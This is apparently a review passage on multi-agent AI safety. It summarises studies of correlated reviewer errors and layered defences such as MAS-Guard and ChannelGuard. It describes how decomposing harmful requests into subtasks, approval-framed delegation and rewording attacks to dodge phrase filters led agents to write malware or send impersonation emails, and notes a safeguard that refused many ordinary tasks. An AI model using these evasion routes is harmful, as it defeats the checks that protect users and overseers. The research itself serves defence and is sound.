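Suppose the author leaves out a needed test in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer that overlooks 10% of needed tests, with lapses unrelated to the author's, misses 10 of those omissions and corrects the other 90. A second copy of the author might be just as accurate overall, also overlooking 10% of needed tests, but these would mostly be the same ones the author leaves out. If the copy misses 60 of the 100 omissions, six times as many reach patients.

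Suppose the copy is replaced by a model from another developer that misses only 30 of the 100. If this reviewer is weaker and wrongly removes the test from 4% of the 900 sound answers, it creates 36 new omissions. The total is then 66, slightly worse than the copy's 60 if the copy removes no tests. A strong reviewer that shares some of the first model's errors can therefore be better than a weak one that shares fewer, which fits the finding that the final model matters more than whether it differs from the first.

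Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected when two models are both accurate. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. As models improve, their remaining mistakes therefore become harder for people to spot and more likely to escape a reviewer built on another good model.

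Different kinds of checker can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high reasoning effort and with explicit warnings about how to read the criteria. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Six agents running on one model, as in the largest tiered team, are therefore worth far less than six independent opinions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may make correlated errors, especially when they share a model.

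Choosing a different model as the checker still seems to help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates three cases: a model checking itself, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares the first and last on seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 62.7% when it picked the best of its own candidate answers, and the average was 69.6% when a panel of models from other families picked by consensus. Because DeepSeek judged alone, the panel's size as well as its diversity may have contributed to the difference. The benchmark questions also have one right answer, whereas a clinical plan can be correct in everything it mentions and still omit something important.

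NOHARM's own grading system includes a small test of the same idea. One Gemini model matches each answer to the experts' list, and a second model corrects the result. Agreement with physicians was 0.804 (1 is perfect) when the second model was also a Gemini model and 0.816 when it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.784, so a different reviewer could have shown little advantage.

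Reviewers can differ in the sources they consult as well as in how they were trained. The clinical tools that consult medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error in NOHARM. A reviewer that can look up the current guideline might notice a missing test that two copies of the same model would both overlook, but only if it does the lookup.

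## When dividing work among roles makes a system less safe

Extra agents often improved the work in the programming and clinical tests. But a system that divides a harmful request among several agents can be more likely to carry it out than a single agent running the same model. This danger comes from how the working agents are arranged, and adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce it.

### Thirteen ways to arrange the same model

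*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 arrangements of agents on three sets of tasks written for single agents. The harmful requests came directly from the user, with 100 for a web browser, 160 for writing code and 44 for a desktop computer. Within each comparison, the requests, scoring and underlying model stayed the same.

The simplest arrangement is one agent with every tool. Three others add a coordinator that gives one executor a general plan, a detailed plan or one action at a time. Three more divide the tools among two, three or four specialists under a coordinator. With four specialists in the browser, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages. Two arrangements keep four specialists but drop the coordinator. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order, and in a mesh, any agent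 can delegate to any other. The last four arrangements give the agents in a coordinated team or a mesh more memory, either of their own earlier reasoning or of everything the team did and wrote.

Each harmful request ended in one of four ways. The system refused during planning, refused during execution after an agent had already delegated some work, took at least one harmful action without finishing the task (partial harm), or completed the harmful task. Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. A spot check of a tenth of the remaining logs still found disagreements with the models' judgments in 7% of cases, so small differences between arrangements are unreliable.

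The table gives the main browser results for GPT-4o, in per cent. The last column is benign performance, measured on 42 harmless tasks.

| Arrangement | Refused at planning | Refused at execution | Partial harm | Completed harm | Harmless tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 92.9 |
| Coordinator and one executor (general plan) | 94 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 83.3 |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 40 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 95.2 |
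| Coordinator and four specialists | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 | 97.6 |
| Chain of four | 53 | 6 | 25 | 16 | 95.2 |
| Mesh of four | 78 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 81.0 |
| Mesh of four, shared memory | 76 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 97.6 |

The two-specialist team completed harmful tasks nearly four times as often as the single agent, and it completed one more harmless task. A developer who tested only harmless tasks would have missed the increase in harm. Counting partial harm, the team did something harmful in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for the single agent.

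The rate of completed harm was 5% for the single executor and 7% for the mesh, compared with 10% for one agent working alone, but with 100 requests these differences are too small to be clear. Both teams also completed fewer harmless tasks than the lone agent. Shared memory removed this shortfall in the mesh, which then finished 41 of the 42 harmless tasks, while its rate of completed harm was 8%. So a team can be useful without being as unsafe as the specialist teams were.

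### A reviewer that checks whether malware works

The coding requests were for malicious programs. A single GPT-4o agent completed 9.4% of them, while a chain of agents working as designer, coder, reviewer and tester completed 42.5% (68 of 160). Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84.4% to 8.1%. The chain solved about as many harmless problems as the single agent (56% against 58%).

The chain's reviewer was instructed to check that the code matched the specification, included every feature, imported the right libraries and contained no logic errors. None of the study's prompts to agents mentioned safety, so when the request was for malware, the reviewer's job was to make sure that the malware worked. In an example published by Hagag and colleagues, a single agent refused to write a program for flooding a network with traffic, but a coordinated team with the same four roles wrote it,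 and the reviewer confirmed that the code was correct and complete. The Inspector's ability to repair other agents' code was useful on ordinary programming problems, but here it would help an attacker.

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain did worst because its order resembles normal engineering work. By the time a harmful request reaches the later agents, it looks like an ordinary specification.

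Adding roles did not always increase harm. In the coordinated coding teams, completed harm fell from 25.6% with two specialists to 17.5% with four. In these teams, 32% to 39% of all requests got past the coordinator but were then refused by specialists. Working agents can therefore do some of a safety agent's job without being told to, although all of these teams still completed more harm than a single agent.

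No structure was safest in every setting. Of the three four-specialist structures, the coordinated team was the least safe in the browser and the safest in coding. Huang and colleagues found that teams with a leader coped best with faulty agents, but those teams may not be the best at refusing harmful requests. On the desktop, GPT-4o completed 2 of 44 harmful tasks alone and at most 8 in a team. It also failed nearly all the harmless desktop tasks, so the low harm there may partly reflect a lack of skill.

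### Newer models and scientific agents

GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, completed none of the harmful browser tasks alone and at most 3% in any arrangement. Its highest rate in coding was 1.2%, in the chain. Strong safety training therefore seems to prevent much of the effect. Rates increased more for weaker models. With two browser specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B.

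Counting only completed harmful tasks makes GPT-5.4's behavior look more consistent across setups than it was. In the browser tasks, the system took at least one harmful action 28% of the time when a coordinator gave one executor a detailed plan, compared with 3% for the single agent. Most of these attempts stopped before the task was finished. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone, 15.9% with simple delegation and 6.8% with four specialists. These differences could easily be due to chance, since they represent 5, 7 and 3 tasks out of 44.

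The requests in these tests were also fixed. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) added an adaptive attack in their paper *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scientific agent frameworks, which add instructions, tools and repeated model calls without changing the model's weights.

The table gives attack success rates as percentages. For direct requests, an attack counts as successful if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. The ranges run from the safest framework to the least safe.

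| Model | Direct request: model alone | Direct request: in a framework | Adaptive attack: model alone | Adaptive attack: in a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2–72 | 56 | 36–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4–50 | 2 | 38–60 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 | 8–28 | 10 | 28–66 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4 | 2–4 | 2 | 8–30 |

Some frameworks reduced harmful compliance and others increased it. With GPT-5.2, the CACTUS framework reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 56% to 36%, while two others raised it to 76%. GPT-6-Luna looked equally safe inside and outside the frameworks on direct requests, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often in all five frameworks than against the model alone. GPT-5.4's near-zero results on fixed requests may therefore understate the risk.

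Lee and colleagues tested whole frameworks, so they can't say how much of the change comes from dividing work among roles. In two frameworks, switching off tools or memory changed the adaptive attack's success rate by at most 6 percentage points. Better scientific performance didn't predict the change either. With GPT-5.2, the STELLA framework raised accuracy on hard science questions from 62% to 76% without increasing harm from direct requests. DrugAgent lowered accuracy to 28% and had the highest rate of harm.

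### What an agent loses when it sees only its own step

One of the browser tasks is to send an email that impersonates a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent saw the whole request and refused. In the team with four specialists, the coordinator told the form-filling agent to enter an address, then a subject, then the text, and told the clicking agent to press "send". Each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only its current instruction. None of them refused, and the team sent the email.

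Hagag and colleagues call this a responsibility gap, because no agent assesses the request from beginning to end. The specialists never see the whole request. The coordinator does, but it has instructions to divide the work and none to judge whether the work should be done.

Lost context explains the specialists' behaviour better than the coordinator's. The coordinator read the same requests in both setups, but it refused 94% of them when it wrote a general plan for one executor and 40% when it directed two specialists. Directing specialists seems to suppress refusal, but Hagag and colleagues didn't isolate why.

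Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the loss of context more directly in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. Each of their 300 desktop tasks begins with a harmless instruction, and the danger appears only in the context or the result. For example, an email might ask the user to install a malicious attachment. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of tasks. The rate was 92.7% when it carried out subtasks from a GPT-5 coordinator. The team could take up to 25 steps and the single agent only 15, so part of the increase may come from having more steps to finish the task.

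In a smaller test, Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but not as part of the team. They gave Claude, working alone, either the user's original instruction or the coordinator's full list of subtasks. The attack success rate was 27.9% with the original instruction and 79.1% with the list. The wording must have caused the gap, because the same agent was working alone both times. The size of the gap won't generalise, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the team did badly.

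Seeing every step was evidently not enough. When Ding and colleagues asked the model to infer the user's aim from the list and then act on that inference, the rate was 86.1%. This fits the memory results of Hagag and colleagues, where sharing all actions and reasoning among the four browser specialists and their coordinator left completed harm at 33%, compared with 31% without sharing. A log of small actions may not reveal a purpose that the user's own sentence makes plain. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also supports this explanation, reporting that agents refuse far less often when a harmful task reaches them as a series of harmless-looking subtasks.

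The coordinator acted more safely when subtasks were larger. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused 5 when each subtask allowed two actions and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one subtask. With larger subtasks, it also sometimes replaced a harmful step with a safe alternative or stopped before an irreversible one, but it never did either with the smallest subtasks. The agent carrying out the work refused at most two tasks in any version of the test.

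A safety agent that sees only the specialists' messages would have the same blind spot. It would need to see the user's original request and what the working agents encounter. Hagag and colleagues did not test monitors, guardrails or any other dedicated safety agent, so their results don't show how much of the damage such an agent could undo.

Ding and colleagues tested a safeguard called MirrorGuard, which reads the screen and the working agent's reasoning at each step and rewrites the reasoning when it detects a risk. On 50 especially difficult tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 24% for one small model and from 96% to 70% for another. It achieved this partly by refusing too readily, and it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks.

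### When an agent trusts another agent's approval

Even an agent that receives the whole task may judge it less carefully if another agent appears to have assessed it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested this with a planner that writes steps and an executor that receives them. They ran 30 harmful scenarios three times each, in text only and with no real tools. In one condition, the executor received the planner's output as an ordinary message. In the other, they told the executor in its standing instructions that the planner had "validated and approved" the task and that the executor should carry out each step.

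| Executor | Complied: ordinary message | Complied: described as approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

Gemini and DeepSeek complied more when they were told of the approval, GPT hardly changed, and Claude complied less. With only 30 scenarios, none of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A second experiment, in which the planner and executor were the same model, gave stronger evidence. The approval raised compliance by 18 to 23 percentage points for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and all three increases remained significant after the correction.

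Liu and colleagues then changed the executor's instructions for GPT and DeepSeek. Both complied 60.0% of the time when told that the planner had validated the task. When told to evaluate the task independently, GPT complied 13.3% of the time and DeepSeek 23.3%. Neutral wording, which told the executor only to process the instructions, gave 70.0% for GPT and 46.7% for DeepSeek. For GPT, removing the claim of approval didn't reduce compliance, but telling the executor to judge the task did. This safeguard adds one sentence to the executor's instructions and needs no extra agent. The researchers report no results for this wording on harmless tasks, so it may also have made the executors refuse legitimate work.

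The exact percentages depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which counted more answers as compliant than two other models did. In a smaller sample, though, the approval raised compliance for Gemini and lowered it for Claude with all three judges.

A safety agent's approval could have the same effect as the planner's. Suppose a reviewer reads each harmful request first, blocks those it recognises and approves the rest. If it misses a share m, and the executor complies with a share c of the requests it believes are approved, then

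harm = m × c.

With DeepSeek's figures, the harm rate is 41.1% without any approval. Approval makes the executor less careful, so a reviewer that checks only correctness, and therefore misses every harmful request, raises the rate to 56.7%. A reviewer that misses 10% of harmful requests lowers it to 0.10 × 56.7%, or 5.7%. A reviewer reduces harm as long as it misses less than about 72% of harmful requests.

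This calculation assumes that the executor is as likely to catch a harmful request the reviewer missed as any other harmful request. The missed requests are probably the more disguised ones, which the executor would also tend to miss. An executor that still judges requests for itself gives a second chance to catch them, so a developer who adds a safety agent shouldn't tell the other agents that safety has been taken care of.

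Liu and colleagues also found that their planner worked mainly as an unintended filter. The GPT executor complied in 6.3% of cases when Claude, the planner, refused, and in 78.6% when Claude wrote steps. They conclude that turning a request into steps can make it more dangerous. But GPT complied with 43.3% of the plainly worded requests when it received them directly, and Claude refused nearly half of those requests. If GPT complied mostly with requests that Claude let through, it would have complied with about 80% of that group even without the steps. The refusals clearly protected the system, but it is less certain that writing steps made it less safe.

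### Approval is not proof

A genuine approval can still be wrong. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, studied tasks such as paying an expense claim after a message says that somebody has approved it. Each task had a version where the claim was true and one where it was false, but the acting agent saw identical text in both. In a test on 24 tasks, adding an authenticated approval raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super requested the action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by similar amounts when it was true. Because the agents could not tell the versions apart, the approval made them act more often but no more accurately. Evidence of only the sender's identity, not their authority, had no consistent effect.

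In another test, where the approvals were invalid, Nemotron still requested the action in 52.1% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. A fixed check inside the payment tool then verified the signatures and blocked every one of these requests. The check worked only as a filter, and the agents requested the action just as often. In 257 cases, the researchers gave the agent the accurate record after a refusal, and it chose a safe next step every time.

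The tool's check can't tell whether a properly signed claim is true. Zhu and colleagues therefore count how many approvers an attacker would have to control to get a false claim through. If Q stands for any group of approvers whose signatures are sufficient, the number is

κ = the size of the smallest Q.

κ is 1 with one approver and 2 if any two of three must sign. Two safety agents raise κ to 2 only if an attacker has to compromise them separately, which is doubtful if both run on the same model and read the same hostile text. Extra approvals can also hinder legitimate work. When two of three approvers had to sign, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims.

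Relying on another agent's account of the evidence carries a similar risk. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that a strong coordinator that delegates its reading to a weaker agent can be nearly as easy to mislead as that agent. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also links greater trust between agents to greater risk, but reports that a guardian agent reduced leaks of sensitive information.

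The route a message takes through a system seems to matter less than its final content. Zhu and colleagues sent identical final messages through different chains of agents and found no large effect in any of 27 comparisons. When the agents could rewrite the message, the effects were larger and differed between models. In one setting, switching to another route lowered the rate of wrongful actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 for Llama.

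### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

A team can also be dangerous when every agent is harmless by itself and no message is misleading. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with an example that has only three capabilities and one rule. In the case of the firm with the log files, they could be:

- u₁: read the customer records
- u₂: send files to outside addresses
- f: send the customer records outside the firm, which is forbidden

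The rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. Write cl(A) for everything that an agent or team can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent that can only read confidential records can't leak them, and neither can an agent that can only send files. Each would pass a safety check on its own, but as a team they could leak the records if the first agent passed the contents to the second.

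The proof depends on a capability that requires two others at once. If every capability needed only one other, a team could reach only what one of its members could already reach alone. Joint requirements are common, and Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks involving several tools. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous.

The theorem also assumes that agents pool their capabilities. If the reading agent has no way to pass the records to the sending agent, the leak can't happen. It further assumes that agents keep capabilities once they acquire them, and that someone has listed the forbidden outcomes and the rules that lead to them. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution.

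For safety agents, the theorem's most important limitation is that it covers what a team could do but not whether any agent would refuse. In the model, adding an agent never removes a capability, so adding a reviewer can't make the team safer and could make it less safe if the reviewer needs access to the customer records. Real reviewers can block actions, which the model doesn't represent.

The theorem is useful for deciding what to check. A safety agent that inspects each agent's permissions separately would approve both agents in the example, so it has to examine the team's combined permissions. The firm could then fix the problem without a language model, by blocking the second agent from sending files to outside addresses.

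## Layered safeguards across a whole multi-agent system

In Spera's example, each agent would pass an inspection on its own, and the danger appears only when the agents work together. A single checkpoint can miss such a danger, which is one reason to layer safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety.

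### What a second layer is worth

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and either check can block, harm gets through only when both miss it:

false negative rate = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

false positive rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%.

A developer could instead block an action only when both checks object, as in Claude Code's two-stage check. Harm then gets through if either one misses it:

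false negative rate = 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%

false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

Real checks often share errors, as the clinical reviewers did. Suppose the second check misses 60% of the harmful actions that the first one misses, and wrongly blocks half of the harmless actions that the first one wrongly blocks. The table shows the expected errors in 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

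| Arrangement | Independent errors: harmful missed | Independent errors: harmless blocked | Shared errors: harmful missed | Shared errors: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 999 | 10 | 999 |
| Either can block | 1 | 1,988 | 6 | 1,499 |
| Both must agree | 19 | 10 | 14 | 500 |

Shared errors reduce the main benefit of each arrangement. If either check can block an action, six times as many harmful actions get through as with independent errors. If both checks must agree to block an action, the system wrongly blocks 50 times as many harmless actions as with independent errors.

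The correlation φ measures how closely the misses of two checks coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checks always fail together. For two checks with the same false negative rate m,

share of harm that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m).

The 60% overlap in the example corresponds to a φ of 0.56. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers in which φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs that could be measured. At those values, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss 3.7% to 7.8% of them, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

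Checks can fail together because some attacks are harder to stop than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the successes in two runs of the same attack against a model with no safeguards. No pair of the seven safeguards in the study was measurably more correlated than that. The overlap may therefore come mostly from the requests and the underlying model. If so, choosing more varied safeguards would not remove it.

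Of those safeguards, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content cut attack success from 74% to 3%, another cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against a second kind of attack, the classifier let through 19% of attempts.

A layer that doesn't check the content carrying an attack has a false negative rate of 100% for that attack, so adding it doesn't reduce the share that gets through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with made-up rates for an insurance assistant. The model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. The same three layers let through 42% of injections hidden in documents, because the input filter never reads the documents. Adding a separate model that reads them but has no permissions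 cuts this to 4.2%. None of these layers stops a user from retrieving a file they aren't allowed to see, which requires access control on the file itself. The input and output filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

### Charters, routes and local checks in MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* describes safeguards for a whole multi-agent system. In one example, a coordinator asks a database agent for departmental statistics and a notification agent to email a summary. The database might contain a malicious instruction to send private records to an outsider.

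The developer writes a charter for each agent, stating its role, the message formats it accepts, the topics and content it must not handle, and its permitted capabilities. For example, the notification agent's charter could prohibit sending a summary to anyone the user hasn't authorised. A control plane links the charters to the running agents, lists which agents may contact each other and sets the response to each violation.

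Local checks run inside each agent. They look for injections in the user's message and in tool results, and for actions with side effects that don't fit what the user wanted. These checks need access to the agent's working loop, so for an outside company's agent, only incoming and outgoing messages can be checked.

Ordinary code enforces the rules on routes, formats and capabilities. For instance, it can reject a message sent directly from the database agent to the email service. Language models judge whether a message's topic fits the charters and carry out the three local checks. The developer can use either pattern matching or a classifier to detect banned content such as passwords.

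Each check can lead to one of four responses: allow the event, give the agent feedback so it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. If the checks disagree, code applies the strictest response, so any one check can block the event. The developer can set a time limit for the checks, but if the checks exceed it, the event goes ahead without their results.

The researchers tested MAS-Guard on four multi-agent and two single-agent benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.6-Terra as the working model. It has no separate figures for a benchmark on data leaks, where almost no attacks succeeded even without safeguards, but the last row includes that benchmark.

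| Risk | No safeguard | Fixed rules only | Topic checks only | Local checks only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions spreading between agents | 24.0 | 22.3 | 12.0 | 23.8 | 11.0 |
| Leaks of private information | 23.1 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Malicious tool use by a single agent | 44.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Inputs that waste reasoning | 34.5 | 33.4 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Injection, impersonation and collusion in teams | 7.6 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
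| All six benchmarks | 27.1 | 26.4 | 21.7 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

The topic checks and local checks mostly stopped different attacks. Topic checks halved the spread of instructions between agents, which local checks barely reduced. Local checks eliminated the attacks that waste reasoning, on which topic checks had no effect. If the two had worked independently across the whole set of attacks, multiplying their effects would give a success rate of 6.2%. The measured rate with both was lower, at 5.1%, because each was effective where the other was weak.

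That advantage disappears within a single kind of risk. For leaks of private information, multiplication gives an expected rate of 2.5% with both checks, but the measured rate was 4.4%. The difference could be due to chance.

In one test, a request to make a quiz for one student grew into a request for the records of every student. The local check and the fixed rules allowed it, but the topic check blocked it. The fixed rules contributed little overall, probably because most of the attacks used permitted routes and formats.

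The overall figure depends heavily on wasted reasoning, which made up 35% of the attacks and accounts for more than half of the fall from 27.1% to 4.8%. Results also varied between working models. With Grok-4.3, MAS-Guard cut the overall rate from 30.9% to 8.8%, but instructions still spread between agents in 26.6% of attempts.

The share of harmless work completed fell slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra and by 0.6 points or less with the two other models. Several rival safeguards reduced it much more. AgentDoG cut attack success to 13.0%, but harmless work completed fell to 25.5%. The researchers left completion of legitimate tasks during an attack for later study. The attack success rates measure only outcomes, so they don't show whether feedback changed what the agents tried to do.

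The charters can be wrong. The researchers used an AI coding agent to write them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. A real developer would have to know in advance what each agent should be allowed to do.

### Protection from the provider and from the application

A system may appear safe because of a layer that its developer doesn't control. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) recorded what stopped each attack on a team with a planner, several workers and an agent that writes the final answer. They call protection from the model or its cloud provider "borrowed safety", because it may disappear when the developer changes models or providers.

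ChannelGuard adds gates at six points, including the user's request, tool results, stored memory and the workers' answers. Each gate compares the text with a fixed list of 20 attack phrases. A small program converts every sentence s and phrase b into a list of numbers, e(s) or e(b), that represents its meaning, and then calculates

risk = the highest cosine similarity between any e(s) and any e(b).

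The gate blocks text with a risk of 0.60 or more, cuts text between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences, and passes the rest. The gates make no language-model calls, but the full system has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each remaining worker's answer five times for safety.

The table shows what stopped 90 attacks on each model through tool results and stored memory. With ChannelGuard, none of them succeeded.

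| Working model | Without ChannelGuard: provider's filter | Without: model itself | Without: attack succeeded | With ChannelGuard: gates | With: provider's filter | With: model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
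| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Only 6 of these 450 attacks succeeded without ChannelGuard. The gates stopped 90 attacks that Llama had resisted without them. The gates were redundant in that test, but they could matter if the developer switched to a weaker model.

ChannelGuard was much more effective against direct injections in the user's request. Their success rate fell from 80% to 3% with Qwen and from 77% to 10% with Llama. With GPT-5 it fell from 33% to 17%, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the gate on the user's request. Without it, the rates rose to 73% for Qwen and 77% for Llama, while removing any other single gate left both models' results unchanged.

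Rewording the attacks to avoid the listed phrases removed nearly all the benefit. The attack success rate fell from 63% to 60% with Qwen and stayed at 57% with Llama and 67% with GPT-5. A language model used as an input classifier stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, but 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. This classifier doesn't inspect tool results or memory, so it would complement the later gates.

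Each result comes from 30 questions, and an attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. On clean inputs, ChannelGuard raised no false alarms with Qwen or Llama and one false alarm with GPT-5. Accuracy on 30 maths problems didn't change. With samples this small, a false alarm rate of several per cent could easily go unnoticed.

### Four defences in a six-agent system

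In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences separately and then together. Their system analyses financial documents using an orchestrator, a compliance agent and four agents for retrieval, coding, analysis and output. They prepared 50 attacks of each of 14 types and ran them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all 2024 models.

The first defence attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message. The receiving agent checks the signature and sets aside unsigned messages. The second is a sanitiser at each agent's boundary, which checks message format and length and uses a small classifier to detect instructions disguised as data. The third restricts each agent's tool permissions to what its role requires. The fourth is a monitoring agent that reads all messages and flags unusual patterns, such as a task sent to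 the wrong agent.

All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Direct injection by the user | Injection through tool results | Injection between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Boundary sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tool permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
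| Monitoring agent | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

In each of the first three columns, one defence accounts for most of the improvement, but signing had no effect on injections through tool results, and sanitising had no effect on injections between agents. The monitoring agent, the only safety agent among the four defences, was the best single defence against manipulation of the orchestrator, where it had the advantage of seeing messages across the whole system.

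Multiplying the defences' separate effects predicts rates of 6.2%, 6.6%, 2.2% and 1.3% with all four in place. The measured rates were lower for the first three kinds of attack and higher for manipulation of the orchestrator. Each difference is only two to four attacks, so the results don't show whether the defences fail independently. Paul and Nandy give an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but weighting the results in the table by the number of attacks gives 3.2%.

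Signing had a large effect, even though a signature only proves who sent a message and a compromised agent could sign a harmful one. The record of each message's origin may help the receiver notice this, but signing and origin records were tested only together. In MAS-Guard, fixed rules about routes and formats had almost no effect, so the value of a fixed rule evidently depends on whether the attack has to break it.

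Paul and Nandy report a 2.3% false positive rate for the sanitiser's classifier and a delay of 225 milliseconds for a job with 15 messages. If the classifier has an independent 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each message, about 29% of such jobs (1 − 0.977¹⁵) would have at least one false alarm. An error rate that seems low at one checkpoint can therefore become a nuisance across a whole system. The paper gives no completion rate for harmless jobs.

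Layered pipelines have been weaker under adaptive testing than fixed tests suggested. Paul and Nandy cite a review that reports success rates above 85% for adaptive attackers against leading defences.

### Redundant layers or separate doors?

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed one safeguard at a time from LoopHarness to see whether the others could replace it. LoopHarness is a set of five safeguards for an agent that works through a queue of tasks without supervision. The researchers tested a single working agent and left multi-agent systems for later research.

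An intake monitor checks that each new task is authorised. A memory guard detects tampering with stored information. An arbiter compares what the agent claims to have done with the record of its actions. A risk record keeps evidence of attacks from one task to the next. A governor restricts or stops the agent when the risk is too high or the agent exceeds set limits.

Wu and colleagues used five families of attack, each aimed at one of these modules, with 200 attempts per family. With all five modules in place, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. Removing a module raised the success rate of the attacks aimed at it by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. In four of the five cases, the success rates of the other families stayed at or near zero. The modules therefore stopped different attacks, and the remaining modules could not compensate for a missing one.

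This result is partly built into the test, because the researchers designed each attack family to target a particular module. Still, it shows that a low overall rate can depend on every module working. Removing one module typically raised the overall rate to between 19% and 20%, because one attack family in five then succeeded almost every time.

The governor was the exception, because without it two families succeeded and the overall rate reached 38.8%. The risk record can show that an attack has occurred, but the governor has to act on that information, so removing either module lets the same attack through. The two modules form one safeguard, and adding more parts that depend on each other in this way creates more ways for it to fail.

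These attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time with or without an older set of four layers. Those layers reset after each task and kept no record of earlier ones, but in most of the attack families the evidence was spread over several tasks.

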